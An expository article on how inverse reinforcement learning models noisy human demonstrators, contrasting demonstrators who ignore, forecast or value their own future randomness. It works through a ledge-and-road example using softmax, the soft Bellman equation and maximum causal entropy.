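# Noisy demonstrators who do or do not anticipate their own future randomness

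## Why a model of human error must say what people expect of themselves

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to infer what a person wants from what they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour, a record of what it could sense and a model of its surroundings. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats this definition. Economists similarly infer people's tastes from their purchases. Biologists have used the method to understand animals, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. The person or agent whose choices serve as evidence is called the demonstrator.

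A state is a situation the demonstrator can be in, such as a street corner, and an action is something they can do there. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, positive for benefits and negative for harms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a policy that collects as much total reward as possible under a given reward function. In the inverse problem, the reward function is unknown and must be inferred from the policy or from a sample of the choices it produces.

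Much of the theory rests on one further quantity, the optimal Q-value, which researchers write as Q*(s,a). It is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. When each action leads to one known next state, and later rewards count as much as early ones, the definition comes down to

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + max over b of Q*(s′,b),

where R(s,a) is the reward for the action itself, s′ is the state it leads to, and b runs over the actions available there. One computes it backwards, last choice first. The "max" stands for a perfect choice at the next state, and the same formula applies at every state after that, so Q* is the value of an action to somebody who will never err again.

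### Noise and the softmax rule

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a researcher needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy arises from their reward function. The simplest assumption is that people act optimally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and cognitive resources. An optimal demonstrator never takes a suboptimal action, so a single mistake rules out every reward function that makes it a mistake, however well that function fits the rest of the behaviour. The reward functions that remain may be useless, since a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out. That paper tries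 to explain more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and it describes such data as inherently noisy.

The usual remedy is the softmax rule, under which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value:

probability of a in s = exp(β × Q(s,a)) / sum over b of exp(β × Q(s,b)).

The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply choices follow value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity the choices become perfect. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, have an example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. With β = 1, route B has a probability of 72%, A 27% and C about 1%. Raise β to 3 and B rises to 95%. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones, though no mistake is impossible. (Some papers, Skalse and Abate's among them, call β the temperature,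 which can confuse a reader who knows the term from physics, where a higher temperature means more randomness.)

β has no meaning apart from the units of reward. If one doubles every reward and halves β, the predicted behaviour stays exactly the same, so observation alone cannot separate the two. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the custom of fixing the temperature at 1 and reading the rewards in whatever units result.

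The same softmax formula can also describe a person who never errs. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning sequences of decisions among a few options, derive it by assuming that each option carries a small extra gain or loss that the person can see and the observer cannot. Under this assumption, the "noise" reflects only what the observer doesn't know. Averaging over the hidden amounts produces softmax probabilities if they follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

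Softmax also describes habit poorly. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a commuter takes route A four days in a row, but softmax still gives route B a 72% probability on the fifth day because it treats each day's error as independent of the last. Their own model, which places the randomness in the choice of a lasting policy, gives route A a 73% probability. The same problem affects any model in which the demonstrator's errors are independent at each step, whatever the demonstrator expects to do later.

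### Later choices inside the present one

For a single choice, the softmax rule is complete once the value of each option is known. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better, mostly involves single choices, because the rater compares two texts and is then finished with them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard β in this setting as a fixed measure of how noisy the feedback is overall.

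In a task with several steps, the value of an action depends on what the person does afterwards. The softmax formula needs a number for each action, and that number depends on which later choices the person expects to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models this with two functions that call each other. The agent's choice depends on expected future utility, which depends on what the agent assumes, possibly wrongly, about its own later choices.

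Skalse and Abate (2025) give an example about a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1 now, exercising gives −16 at the next step, and enjoying the results gives 30 at the step after. The agent discounts each reward by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. At the moment of purchase, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the agent goes home. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* uses the term Naive for an agent that expects to follow its plan, and Sophisticated for one that foresees its change of heart. Here the Naive agent buys the membership and wastes it, while the Sophisticated agent never buys, even though both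 have the same preferences and discount the future in the same way. An observer who sees someone decline a membership therefore cannot tell whether that person dislikes exercise or is realistic about their own willpower, unless the observer has some idea of what the person expects of themselves.

Anticipating one's own bias does not remove it. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), sophisticated agents know what their later selves will do, but they still overweight immediate costs when they choose.

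The gym agent's bias pushes it the same way every time, but whether people anticipate their own errors also matters when those errors are random. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper gives the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several connections, which is slightly faster unless the traveller misses one. A traveller who expects to miss a connection now and then may sensibly take the direct train, even though a perfect traveller would not. Skalse and Abate use this example to support a model that rewards randomness for its own sake, but it seems to require only that the traveller foresee missing a connection, not that they value keeping several routes in play.

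That leaves room for three kinds of demonstrator, and mistaking one for another can distort the reward that an observer infers:

- A noise-unaware demonstrator chooses noisily now, but values each action as if every later choice will be optimal.
- A noise-aware demonstrator forecasts the later errors and counts what they cost.
- A soft-optimal demonstrator plans with later randomness in view and also gives it a value, the entropy bonus, for spreading choice over several actions.

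### Two meanings of "Boltzmann-rational"

Researchers call many noisy demonstrators "Boltzmann-rational", whether or not those demonstrators anticipate their own future randomness. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls the softmax policy the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. But the two main uses of "Boltzmann-rational" lead to different predictions.

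In the per-step use of softmax, the demonstrator applies it to Q* separately in each state. Ramachandran and Amir built their method on this likelihood. They reasoned that a demonstrator trying to maximize total reward looks for the action with the highest Q*, and so should be more likely to take actions with higher Q*. They chose the exponential form because it fits their assumptions and is "easy to reason with", which is a fair reason for a modelling choice but not evidence about how people plan. The person in their model can err at every step but values each action as though they would make no errors afterwards, which makes them a noise-unaware demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still uses softmax this way, applying it to a demonstrator's estimates that approach Q* with experience.

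When the exponential rule is applied to whole trajectories (full sequences of states and actions), a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). Laidlaw and Dragan define Boltzmann rationality this way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) has a broader version, in which the person chooses among options that need not be trajectories, and each option's reward comes from the trajectories it corresponds to. In robotics, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) offers a "Boltzmann noisily-rational model" as one way to assign probabilities to whole demonstrations. When every action's outcome is certain, the trajectory rule produces exactly the behaviour of a soft-optimal demonstrator. In a world with chance events, the match is less simple, and Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that such events have a limited effect on behaviour to get a formula they could compute.

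Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two rules with three equally good paths from A to B. The trajectory rule gives each path a probability of one third, while the per-step rule gives path 3 a probability of 50% and paths 1 and 2 25% each. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch, so the traveller at A chooses between two equally good actions with equal probability, and a traveller who takes the shared stretch does the same at the next fork. The per-step rule therefore makes path 3 more likely even though the traveller doesn't prefer it. The per-step probabilities also change for the return trip from B to A.

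Both rules were fitted to a set of recorded taxi trips and then used to predict 7,403 others from their start and end points. The most likely path under the trajectory rule matched 78.8% of the distance actually driven, on average, against 77.3% under the per-step rule. The difference is statistically significant but small. It comes from drivers in a road network, where a wrong turn wastes a few minutes, and it would be rash to assume that it holds where mistakes have serious consequences.

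Even the per-step formula does not guarantee the per-step meaning, because authors define Q differently. Pitis pairs the softmax policy with values that include the entropy bonus. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) likewise calls an agent that maximises reward and entropy together "Boltzmann-rational", though this is the soft-optimal demonstrator. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) replaces the "max" in the value formula with an average weighted by the softmax probabilities, so the value of an action accounts for future noise but includes no entropy bonus. All three write the policy as proportional to exp(βQ). A reader can tell which demonstrator a paper assumes by checking what its value formula has where Q* has the "max", rather than by relying on the name.

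### The ledge and the road

A walker at a fork can reach the same goal by a ledge or a road. The ledge takes three steps and the road takes four, and each step gives a reward of −1. At each step on the ledge, the walker can instead step off, which gives a reward of −4 and ends the walk. On the road, the walker has no other action. Choosing a route and reaching the goal both give a reward of 0, rewards are not discounted, and β = 1. There are five possible walks.

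| Walk | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Ledge, all three steps | −3 |
| Ledge, stepping off at the first step | −4 |
| Ledge, stepping off at the second step | −5 |
| Ledge, stepping off at the third step | −6 |
| Road | −4 |

A walker who never errs takes the ledge, which costs 1 less than the road. Suppose instead that the walker knows they will step off with some fixed probability at every step of the ledge. If that probability is one in ten, the ledge costs 3.52 on average and is still better than the road. If it is one in three, the ledge costs 4.22 on average and the road is better. The fork and the costs are the same in both cases, and only the walker's forecast has changed.

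Under the softmax rule, the chance of stepping off depends on how much worse stepping off looks than walking on, which depends on what the walker expects to happen on the remaining steps. This difficulty doesn't arise on the road, where the walker can't make a mistake. The route a walker with β = 1 tends to take therefore depends on what the walker expects.

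## Computing the choices of a demonstrator who expects to act optimally later

A noise-unaware walker expects to make no mistakes on the ledge. That makes the walker's choices easy to compute, because the values come from an ordinary planning problem with no noise in it. The researcher starts by solving for Q* in every state with the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. When actions can have uncertain results, the equation is

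Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × max over b of Q*(s′,b),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If the task has a last step, one works backwards from it. If it goes on forever and later rewards count for less, one can start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle, which is called value iteration.

After computing Q*, the researcher applies the softmax rule once in each state to turn the values into probabilities, and does not feed those probabilities back into the Bellman equation. As Skalse and Abate note, Q* is unique even where several policies are optimal, so a reward function and a value of β give exactly one set of predicted choice probabilities.

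### The ledge, worked backwards

On the last step of the ledge, walking on gives −1 and reaches the goal, while stepping off gives −4. The better of these is −1, so walking on from the second step is worth −1 − 1 = −2, and walking on from the first is worth −3. Stepping off is worth −4 everywhere. With β = 1, softmax gives these probabilities:

| Position on the ledge | Q* of walking on | Q* of stepping off | Probability of stepping off |
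|---|---|---|---|
| First step | −3 | −4 | 27% |
| Second step | −2 | −4 | 12% |
| Third step | −1 | −4 | 5% |

At the fork, Q* is −3 for the ledge and −4 for the road. The walker takes the ledge with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%.

The size of the drop doesn't affect that figure as long as stepping off is worse than walking on. If the reward for stepping off were −400, the "max" would still select walking on at every step, the ledge would still be worth −3, and the walker would still take it 73% of the time. Once on the ledge, however, the walker's chance of stepping off would fall to practically nothing. If stepping off gave only −2, it would be the best move at the first step, so the ledge would be worth −2 and the walker would take it 88% of the time.

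The model leaves out randomness in the demonstrator's future choices but includes randomness in the outcomes of actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses the example of a golfer who cannot be sure where a shot will land, with harder shots being less certain. That uncertainty belongs to P(s′|s,a), so Q* already includes it. Suppose that one in ten attempts to continue along the ledge ends in a slip off it. The ledge is then worth −3.52, and the noise-unaware walker takes it only 62% of the time. The prediction depends on whether a researcher classes slips as bad choices or as accidents, even if slips are equally common in both cases.

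### A forecast the walker does not meet

The walker values the ledge at −3, which would be correct if the walker were certain to walk on at every step. But the probabilities in the table imply that this walker reaches the end only 61% of the time. The ledge's true value to the walker can be found by working backwards again, replacing the "max" with an average over the walker's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. The third step is then worth −1.14, the second −2.36 and the first −3.53, so the walker's forecast of −3 is too high by 0.53.

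Adding up the average loss at each step, weighted by the chance of reaching that step, gives the same shortfall. The first step contributes 0.27, because the walker has a 27% chance of losing 1 there. The second contributes 0.17 and the third 0.09. In general, the gap between Q* and what a noise-unaware demonstrator earns is the sum of these losses over all the later states they pass through, so longer tasks tend to produce larger gaps.

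Very large drops produce only small gaps. If one of two actions is worse by x, softmax picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(βx)), and the average loss is x times that. With β = 1, the average loss never exceeds about 0.28, because the probability of a mistake eventually falls faster than x grows. With a reward of −10 for stepping off, the ledge is really worth −3.01, and the walker's forecast is nearly correct. The forecast is most harmful when a task offers many chances to make moderately bad mistakes.

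With more noise, the walker can favor the worse route. At β = 0.3 and the original drop, the ledge is really worth −4.15, so the road is better, but the walker still values the ledge at −3 and takes it 57% of the time. Lowering β further brings this rate closer to 50% but never below it, so a noise-unaware walker never comes to prefer the road, however unreliable their footing.

### When it makes sense to expect no further errors

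Some people can reasonably expect to act optimally later. Someone who rarely lapses may be surprised by each lapse and have no reason to plan for the next. A tired person choosing tomorrow's route tonight may expect to concentrate better in the morning. The expectation is also reasonable if somebody else will make the later choices, as when a passenger picks the destination and a reliable driver does the rest. In the last two cases, though, the later choices should have a higher β than the present one. The standard model gives every choice the same β, so it describes a person who always expects to concentrate better later but never does.

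The forecast is harder to defend for someone who repeats the task. A walker who steps off the ledge on 39% of crossings would presumably notice. Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that stays the same over time and does not depend on earlier actions or observations, so the demonstrator in their model can't respond to this. People have the best chance of learning to expect a consistent error, such as the commuter's habit of taking route A.

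A demonstrator that correctly predicts its future preferences is not necessarily noise-aware. Skalse and Abate build softmax versions of the Naive and Sophisticated agents from the gym example. With β = 1, the Naive version buys the membership 73% of the time. The Sophisticated version foresees that it will prefer to go home, so it values the purchase at −1 and buys 27% of the time. But once it has joined, softmax gives it a 27% chance of exercising. Exercising adds 2 to the value of buying, as judged at purchase, so buying is actually worth −0.46. The Sophisticated agent foresees its change in preference but not its own randomness, so it undervalues the membership. Skalse and Abate prove that both kinds of agent become optimal agents under exponential discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. The softmax versions of both then reduce to softmax over Q*.

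### Inferring rewards with the model

Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and raises or lowers it according to how well that candidate predicts the observed choices. Suppose an observer knows the rewards on the ledge but is unsure whether the road is worth −4 or −2 to the walker, and thinks the two equally likely. The noise-unaware model gives the ledge a probability of 73% if the road is worth −4 and 27% if it is worth −2. If the walker takes the ledge once, the probability that the road is worth −4 rises to 73%. After three such choices, it is 95%.

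Ramachandran and Amir do the same for whole reward functions, modeling the demonstrator with a softmax over Q*. They write α for β, describe it as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well, and hold it fixed rather than inferring it.

Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the updated probabilities wrongly treats a varying sum as a constant. Turning exp(αQ*) into a probability requires dividing by its sum over the available actions, which depends on the candidate reward function. They absorb this sum into a constant that is the same for all candidates. In the endless, discounted tasks they study, adding 1 to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged but raises every Q*, so their formula wrongly gives more support to the candidate with the higher rewards. Dividing by each candidate's own sum fixes this.

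They tested the method on randomly generated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent. One learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method for estimating Q*, and they stopped it from fully converging. The other maximised reward over slightly fewer future steps than the task called for. The method recovered rewards substantially better than an algorithm Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. The second agent is short-sighted rather than noisy, so the method seems to tolerate some mismatch between model and demonstrator. However, the experiments had no human demonstrators, so they provide no evidence that people plan as if they will make no further errors.

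### Why the model is convenient

The main drawback of the method is that it must compute a separate Q* for every candidate reward function, which Ramachandran and Amir describe as computationally demanding. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the computation by moving through the candidates in small steps and storing the policy that is optimal for the current one. While that policy stays optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and can be updated quickly. When a small change in the rewards makes another action better, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of improvement are enough to find it.

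This shortcut works because each candidate poses an ordinary planning problem, with an optimal policy to track. Any standard planning software can solve such a problem without modification. β enters only at the end, so a researcher can try many values of β with the same Q*. On the ledge, the gap of 1 at the fork gives 73% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.5. In models where the demonstrator anticipates its own noise, β is part of the Bellman equation, so each new value requires a new solution.

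Noisily-optimal models in general also need little data. Laidlaw and Dragan contrast them with models that learn human behaviour directly from examples, which work only where researchers can gather a lot of data in the environment of interest. A model based on rewards can predict what people will do in a new environment if they are close to optimal. The noise-unaware forecast also does least harm when demonstrators are close to optimal, because a demonstrator who rarely errs loses little by ignoring future errors.

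### A similar formula in psychology

Psychologists use what looks like the same formula to study how people infer one another's goals. In inverse planning, an observer watches someone move and infers which goal would make those movements a sensible plan. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), as Ramachandran and Amir do, but defines Q as the expected cost of taking the action and then "executing policy π afterwards", where π is the noisy policy itself. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, likewise defines the value of a state as the expected total cost of reaching the goal while following the softmax policy. The person being watched is therefore noise-aware in both papers, so neither is an example of softmax over Q*.

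The better-known 2009 article by Baker and colleagues is less clear. Its main text describes a softmax over "the expected value (negative expected cost) of each available action", which fits either model, and leaves the algorithm to an appendix. The safer guess is that the article uses the noisy policy, as the two earlier papers do.

The experiments can't settle the question either. In the first experiment of the 2007 paper, 16 people watched short animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of several models. A model that gives the alien one fixed goal and treats any detour as noise had a correlation of at most 0.83 with the ratings. A model in which the alien can change its goal reached 0.98. Participants saw a change of goal in much of the movement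 that the simpler model had to treat as random error.

The value of β made much less difference. For the best version of the changing-goal model, the correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.98 as β went from 0.25 to 4. If the ratings barely distinguish a very noisy alien from a fairly reliable one, they are unlikely to show whether the alien allows for its own noise. The mazes also have no ledges, which makes this even harder to detect. A wrong step adds a little distance and the alien can usually walk back, so expecting such errors probably makes every route look longer without much changing which one looks best.

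These ratings are also evidence about onlookers, who may be wrong about how other people plan. The models in the 2009 article assume, among other things, that agents choose actions probabilistically according to expected value, and Baker and colleagues call for future research to test these background assumptions explicitly. They also suggest measuring how observers themselves plan in a task and checking whether this predicts how they interpret someone else's behaviour in the same task.

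## Computing the choices of a soft-optimal demonstrator

A soft-optimal demonstrator maximises expected total reward plus an entropy bonus for every choice it makes. Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over the available actions. If p(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

H = −(sum over a of p(a) × log p(a)),

where log is the natural logarithm. A certain choice has an entropy of 0, a coin toss between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, and an even spread over n actions has an entropy of log n. The bonus is H/β, so it counts for more when β is low.

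### The soft Bellman equation

Suppose that the demonstrator is in state s and already knows the value Q(s,a) of each action. It must pick the probabilities that make the average Q plus H/β as large as possible. Raising p(a) slightly changes this total at the rate

Q(s,a) − (log p(a) + 1)/β.

If one action had a higher rate than another, the demonstrator could gain by shifting some probability towards it. The rates are therefore all equal at the best mixture, so log p(a) must be βQ(s,a) plus the same constant for every action. This is the softmax rule, which is optimal for a demonstrator who values spread as well as reward.

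The total that this mixture achieves is the value of the state:

V(s) = (1/β) × log(sum over a of exp(βQ(s,a))).

To plan over several steps, the demonstrator uses V for whichever state comes next:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × V(s′).

These two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary one only in having V(s′) where the ordinary one has the "max". Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe V as a "soft" maximum, since it lies close to the largest Q when one action is far ahead of the rest. (Some papers call V itself the softmax, which is easy to confuse with the choice rule of that name.)

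Researchers can solve the soft Bellman equation with the same methods as the ordinary one. For endless tasks in which later rewards count for less, econirl's technical page *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence* proves that each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, so the values converge to a single solution.

### The ledge with an entropy bonus

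On the last step of the ledge, walking on is worth −1 and stepping off is worth −4, as before. With β = 1, the value of being on that step is log(e^−1 + e^−4) = −0.95, slightly higher than the −1 for a walker who never errs. Walking on from the second step is therefore worth −1 − 0.95 = −1.95, and the same calculation is repeated back to the fork.

| Position on the ledge | Soft Q of walking on | Soft Q of stepping off | V | Probability of stepping off |
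|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | −2.83 | −4 | −2.56 | 24% |
| Second step | −1.95 | −4 | −1.83 | 11% |
| Third step | −1 | −4 | −0.95 | 5% |

At the fork, the ledge is worth −2.56 and the road −4, so the soft-optimal walker takes the ledge with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.44), or 81%. The noise-unaware walker takes it 73% of the time. The soft-optimal walker foresees that it may step off the ledge, and is more willing to use it.

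This is because the drop counts as one more option. If a fence made it impossible to step off, the ledge would be worth exactly −3 and the soft-optimal walker would take it 73% of the time. Removing the fence adds a worse action at each of three steps, and each addition raises V. The road offers no such choices, so its value doesn't increase in this way.

### Why the value never falls below the best action

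The denominator of the softmax rule equals exp(βV(s)), so the probability of an action is exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). Taking logs and rearranging gives

V(s) = Q(s,a) − (1/β) × log p(a),

which holds for every action in the state. Averaging both sides over the actions, weighted by their probabilities, leaves V(s) unchanged on the left. On the right it gives the expected Q plus H/β. So V is the average value of what the demonstrator will do plus the entropy bonus.

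The same line shows that V is never below the value of any action. A probability is at most 1, so its log is at most 0, and subtracting it from Q never lowers the result. The bonus therefore at least offsets the loss from sometimes choosing worse actions. Pitis notes that V exceeds the best action's value by at most (log n)/β, where n is the number of actions, and that it reaches this limit when all the actions are equally good.

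On the third step of the ledge, the average value of the walker's action is −1.14 and the entropy is 0.19, which add up to −0.95. Over the whole ledge, the walker averages −3.51 in reward and 0.95 in entropy bonuses. It correctly expects to reach the far end on 64% of crossings, but because of the bonuses, it values the ledge more highly than a walker who never falls does.

In unusual tasks these values can grow without limit. Pitis gives the example of an agent that can repeat either of two actions forever. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, while the risky one gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. An agent that never errs always takes the safe action, for a total of 20. A soft-optimal agent takes the risky action with some probability at every step, and if β is below about 0.38, that probability is high enough that the soft Bellman equation has no finite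 solution. The problem cannot arise when every action discounts the future.

### An observer who assumes as little as possible

The model came from the problem of drawing conclusions from limited data. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) consider an observer who knows how the world responds to actions and has recorded the averages of some features of behaviour, such as the number of steps walked and the number of falls. Many policies would reproduce those averages. Ziebart et al. select the one with the most causal entropy, because it requires the observer to assume the least beyond the data. Causal entropy is the uncertainty about each action given only what the demonstrator could have known when taking it.

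Solving this problem gives each feature a weight, and the resulting policy obeys the soft Bellman equation with the weighted sum of features as the reward. To fit the weights, the researcher guesses them, solves the soft Bellman equation, compares the predicted feature averages with the recorded ones, adjusts each weight to narrow the gap, and repeats. On the ledge and road, the rewards used so far imply that 29% of walks end in a fall. If the records showed 15%, and the reward per step stayed at −1, the researcher would need to lower the reward for stepping off from −4 to about −4.8.

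In this derivation, the entropy represents the observer's ignorance. Gleave and Toyer describe the same mathematics as a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, but the observer's ignorance is no reason to think that people enjoy being unpredictable. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the argument from ignorance to choose what it calls the "least biased explanation of the data".

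Suppose that an observer must assign probabilities to each action in advance and suffers a loss equal to minus the log of the probability given to the action that occurs. This loss is small for confident correct predictions and very large for confident wrong ones. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the worst-case expected loss over all ways of behaving that fit the recorded averages. This guarantee is a good reason for a cautious forecaster to use the model, but we can infer little from it about how a particular walker plans, since it covers all the walkers who would fit the data, and most of those may be nothing like real people. The guarantee also depends on recording the right features.

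Their paper tests the method on imperfect demonstrations. They added noise to the actions of an optimal controller for hovering a simulated helicopter and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. An older method, which looks for costs that make the demonstrations optimal, performed poorly because no such costs existed. Maximum causal entropy matched the average performance of the noisy flights, as it must by design. A controller that was optimal for the costs it inferred flew at least as well as the demonstrations. The method can thus recover useful goals from noisy behaviour, at least when the noise is artificial.

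### Whole paths and chance events

In a world without chance events, soft-optimal behaviour matches the trajectory rule. Gleave and Toyer prove this by multiplying the choice probabilities along a path. Each probability is exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the reward for the action plus the V of the next state. In the product, every V except the first cancels, which leaves exp(β × total reward) divided by exp(βV) for the starting state.

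For example, with β = 1, the walker crosses the whole ledge 52% of the time and takes the road 19% of the time. It also steps off the ledge at the first step 19% of the time, because that walk has the same total reward as the road, −4. It steps off at the second step 7% of the time and at the third 3%. The four walks that use the ledge add up to 81%, the same probability we got from the soft Bellman equation.

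On this view, as β approaches 0 and the walker becomes very noisy, all five walks become equally likely, so the probability of taking the ledge approaches 80%. For a noise-unaware walker, it would approach 50%.

The match no longer holds when actions have uncertain results. A natural extension of the trajectory rule multiplies exp(β × total reward) by the probability of the chance events along the path. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A traveller can reach a goal by a safe route or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to disaster the other half. The goal has a reward of 1 and the disaster −100.

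With β = 1 and no discounting, the extended rule assigns a probability of two thirds to the safe route, one third to a successful shortcut, and almost zero to a disastrous shortcut. No traveller could behave like this, because half of all attempts at the shortcut end in disaster. Under this rule, the traveller can in effect choose good luck for a small penalty. With enough discounting, which favours the quicker route, the shortcut becomes the more likely choice. The soft Bellman equation instead averages over the two outcomes before the traveller chooses, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 and the traveller almost never tries it.

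A related mistake is to reward the entropy of whole paths, including the randomness that comes from the world. Imagine two buttons that both give a reward of 0. One always turns on a white light, and the other turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. Maximising the entropy of whole paths makes all three outcomes equally likely, so the demonstrator presses the second button two thirds of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator presses each button half the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that causal entropy removes the bonus for the world's randomness, which would otherwise draw the demonstrator towards unpredictable places.

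### Reading the noise as private tastes

Economists reached the same equation by assuming that people do not err. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust hypothesized that Zurcher followed an optimal rule based on both facts that a researcher could see and facts that a researcher could not. If Zurcher replaced an engine earlier than its recorded condition seemed to justify, he may have known something about it that was not in the records.

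In the standard version of this model, the softmax probabilities come from hidden, Gumbel-distributed gains and losses, which economists call taste shocks. The shocks are independent across actions, average zero and have a spread set by 1/β, and the person learns them just before choosing. The highest sum of Q and shock averages (1/β) × log(sum over a of exp(βQ(s,a))), which is V. The person knows no more about future shocks than the observer does, so V is also the value they expect a state to have when they plan.

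This reading explains why V never falls below the value of the best action. A walker who is free to step off will do so only on days when that is the better choice, so the freedom can't hurt. The bonus is the average gain from being able to respond to circumstances.

econirl's page shows that the two models produce the same policy and the same distribution of observed paths, provided the scales match. Choices alone therefore cannot reveal whether a demonstrator has an entropy bonus or taste shocks. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help. A railing along the ledge would take something away from a walker who sometimes has a good reason to step off, but it would be a kindness to a walker who slips.

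Taste shocks also behave oddly in tasks with several steps, because they attach to every action, including one that only decides which choices will be available later. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, point out that a person in this model gains from the act of choosing, and so prefers to make a decision early even if the consequences arrive at the same time either way. People do sometimes like to get a decision over with, but they also put decisions off to learn more.

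### Pitis's case for the bonus

Pitis defends the entropy bonus with axioms about how an agent ought to choose. The bonus appears to conflict with expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the weighted average of its outcomes. A softmax choice looks like a gamble over actions, yet V is higher than the average Q. Pitis argues that the average is the right value when chance determines the outcome, but that an agent making its own choice keeps the ability to do something else. Pitis calls the extra value of this ability an option premium.

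The first axiom about choice is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. With three or more actions, the ratio for a difference of d₁ + d₂ must therefore equal the ratio for d₁ times the ratio for d₂. If better actions are always more likely, only an exponential function has this property.

A further axiom, which Pitis calls Value IIA, fixes the size of the premium. It requires the probability of an action to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. Combined with the condition that improving an option never lowers the value of the whole set, it gives

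probability of a = 1 − exp(−β × value lost without a).

The first step of the ledge fits this formula. Removing the option of stepping off would lower the step's value from −2.56 to −2.83, a loss of 0.27. The walker's chance of stepping off there is 24%, which matches 1 − e^−0.27.

Value IIA rules out a demonstrator who values a state at the plain average of Q. If several actions are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, but each action's probability still depends on how many there are. The noise-aware demonstrator therefore violates the axiom by definition, and this is not evidence against it as a model of people. Pitis presents the axioms as advice for designing agents rather than a description of human choice, and calls Value IIA a strong assumption. Pitis also concedes that the axioms assume choice is valuable and do not explain why.

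The premise is reasonable for someone who may learn something and change course. It is much less reasonable for someone whose foot slips, because that person cannot do otherwise at the moment of slipping.

### Duplicate actions

The bonus also depends on how a researcher divides behaviour into actions. Suppose the researcher records stepping off with the left foot and with the right foot as two actions, each with a reward of −4. The ledge is the same, but its value rises from −2.56 to −2.26, and the walker now takes it 85% of the time. With ten ways of stepping off, the figure is 95%. Splitting one action into two identical ones raises the value of a state by at most (log 2)/β, which happens when the original action was the only one available.

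Duplicate options skew the choice probabilities in every softmax model. Pitis describes a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one distinct response 9%. For the noise-unaware walker, duplicates affect only the choices made in the state where they occur. Having two ways to step off the ledge makes a fall more likely, but it doesn't change the "max", so the walker still takes the ledge 73% of the time. In the soft-optimal model, duplicates also change the value of the state, which affects choices made long before the demonstrator reaches it.

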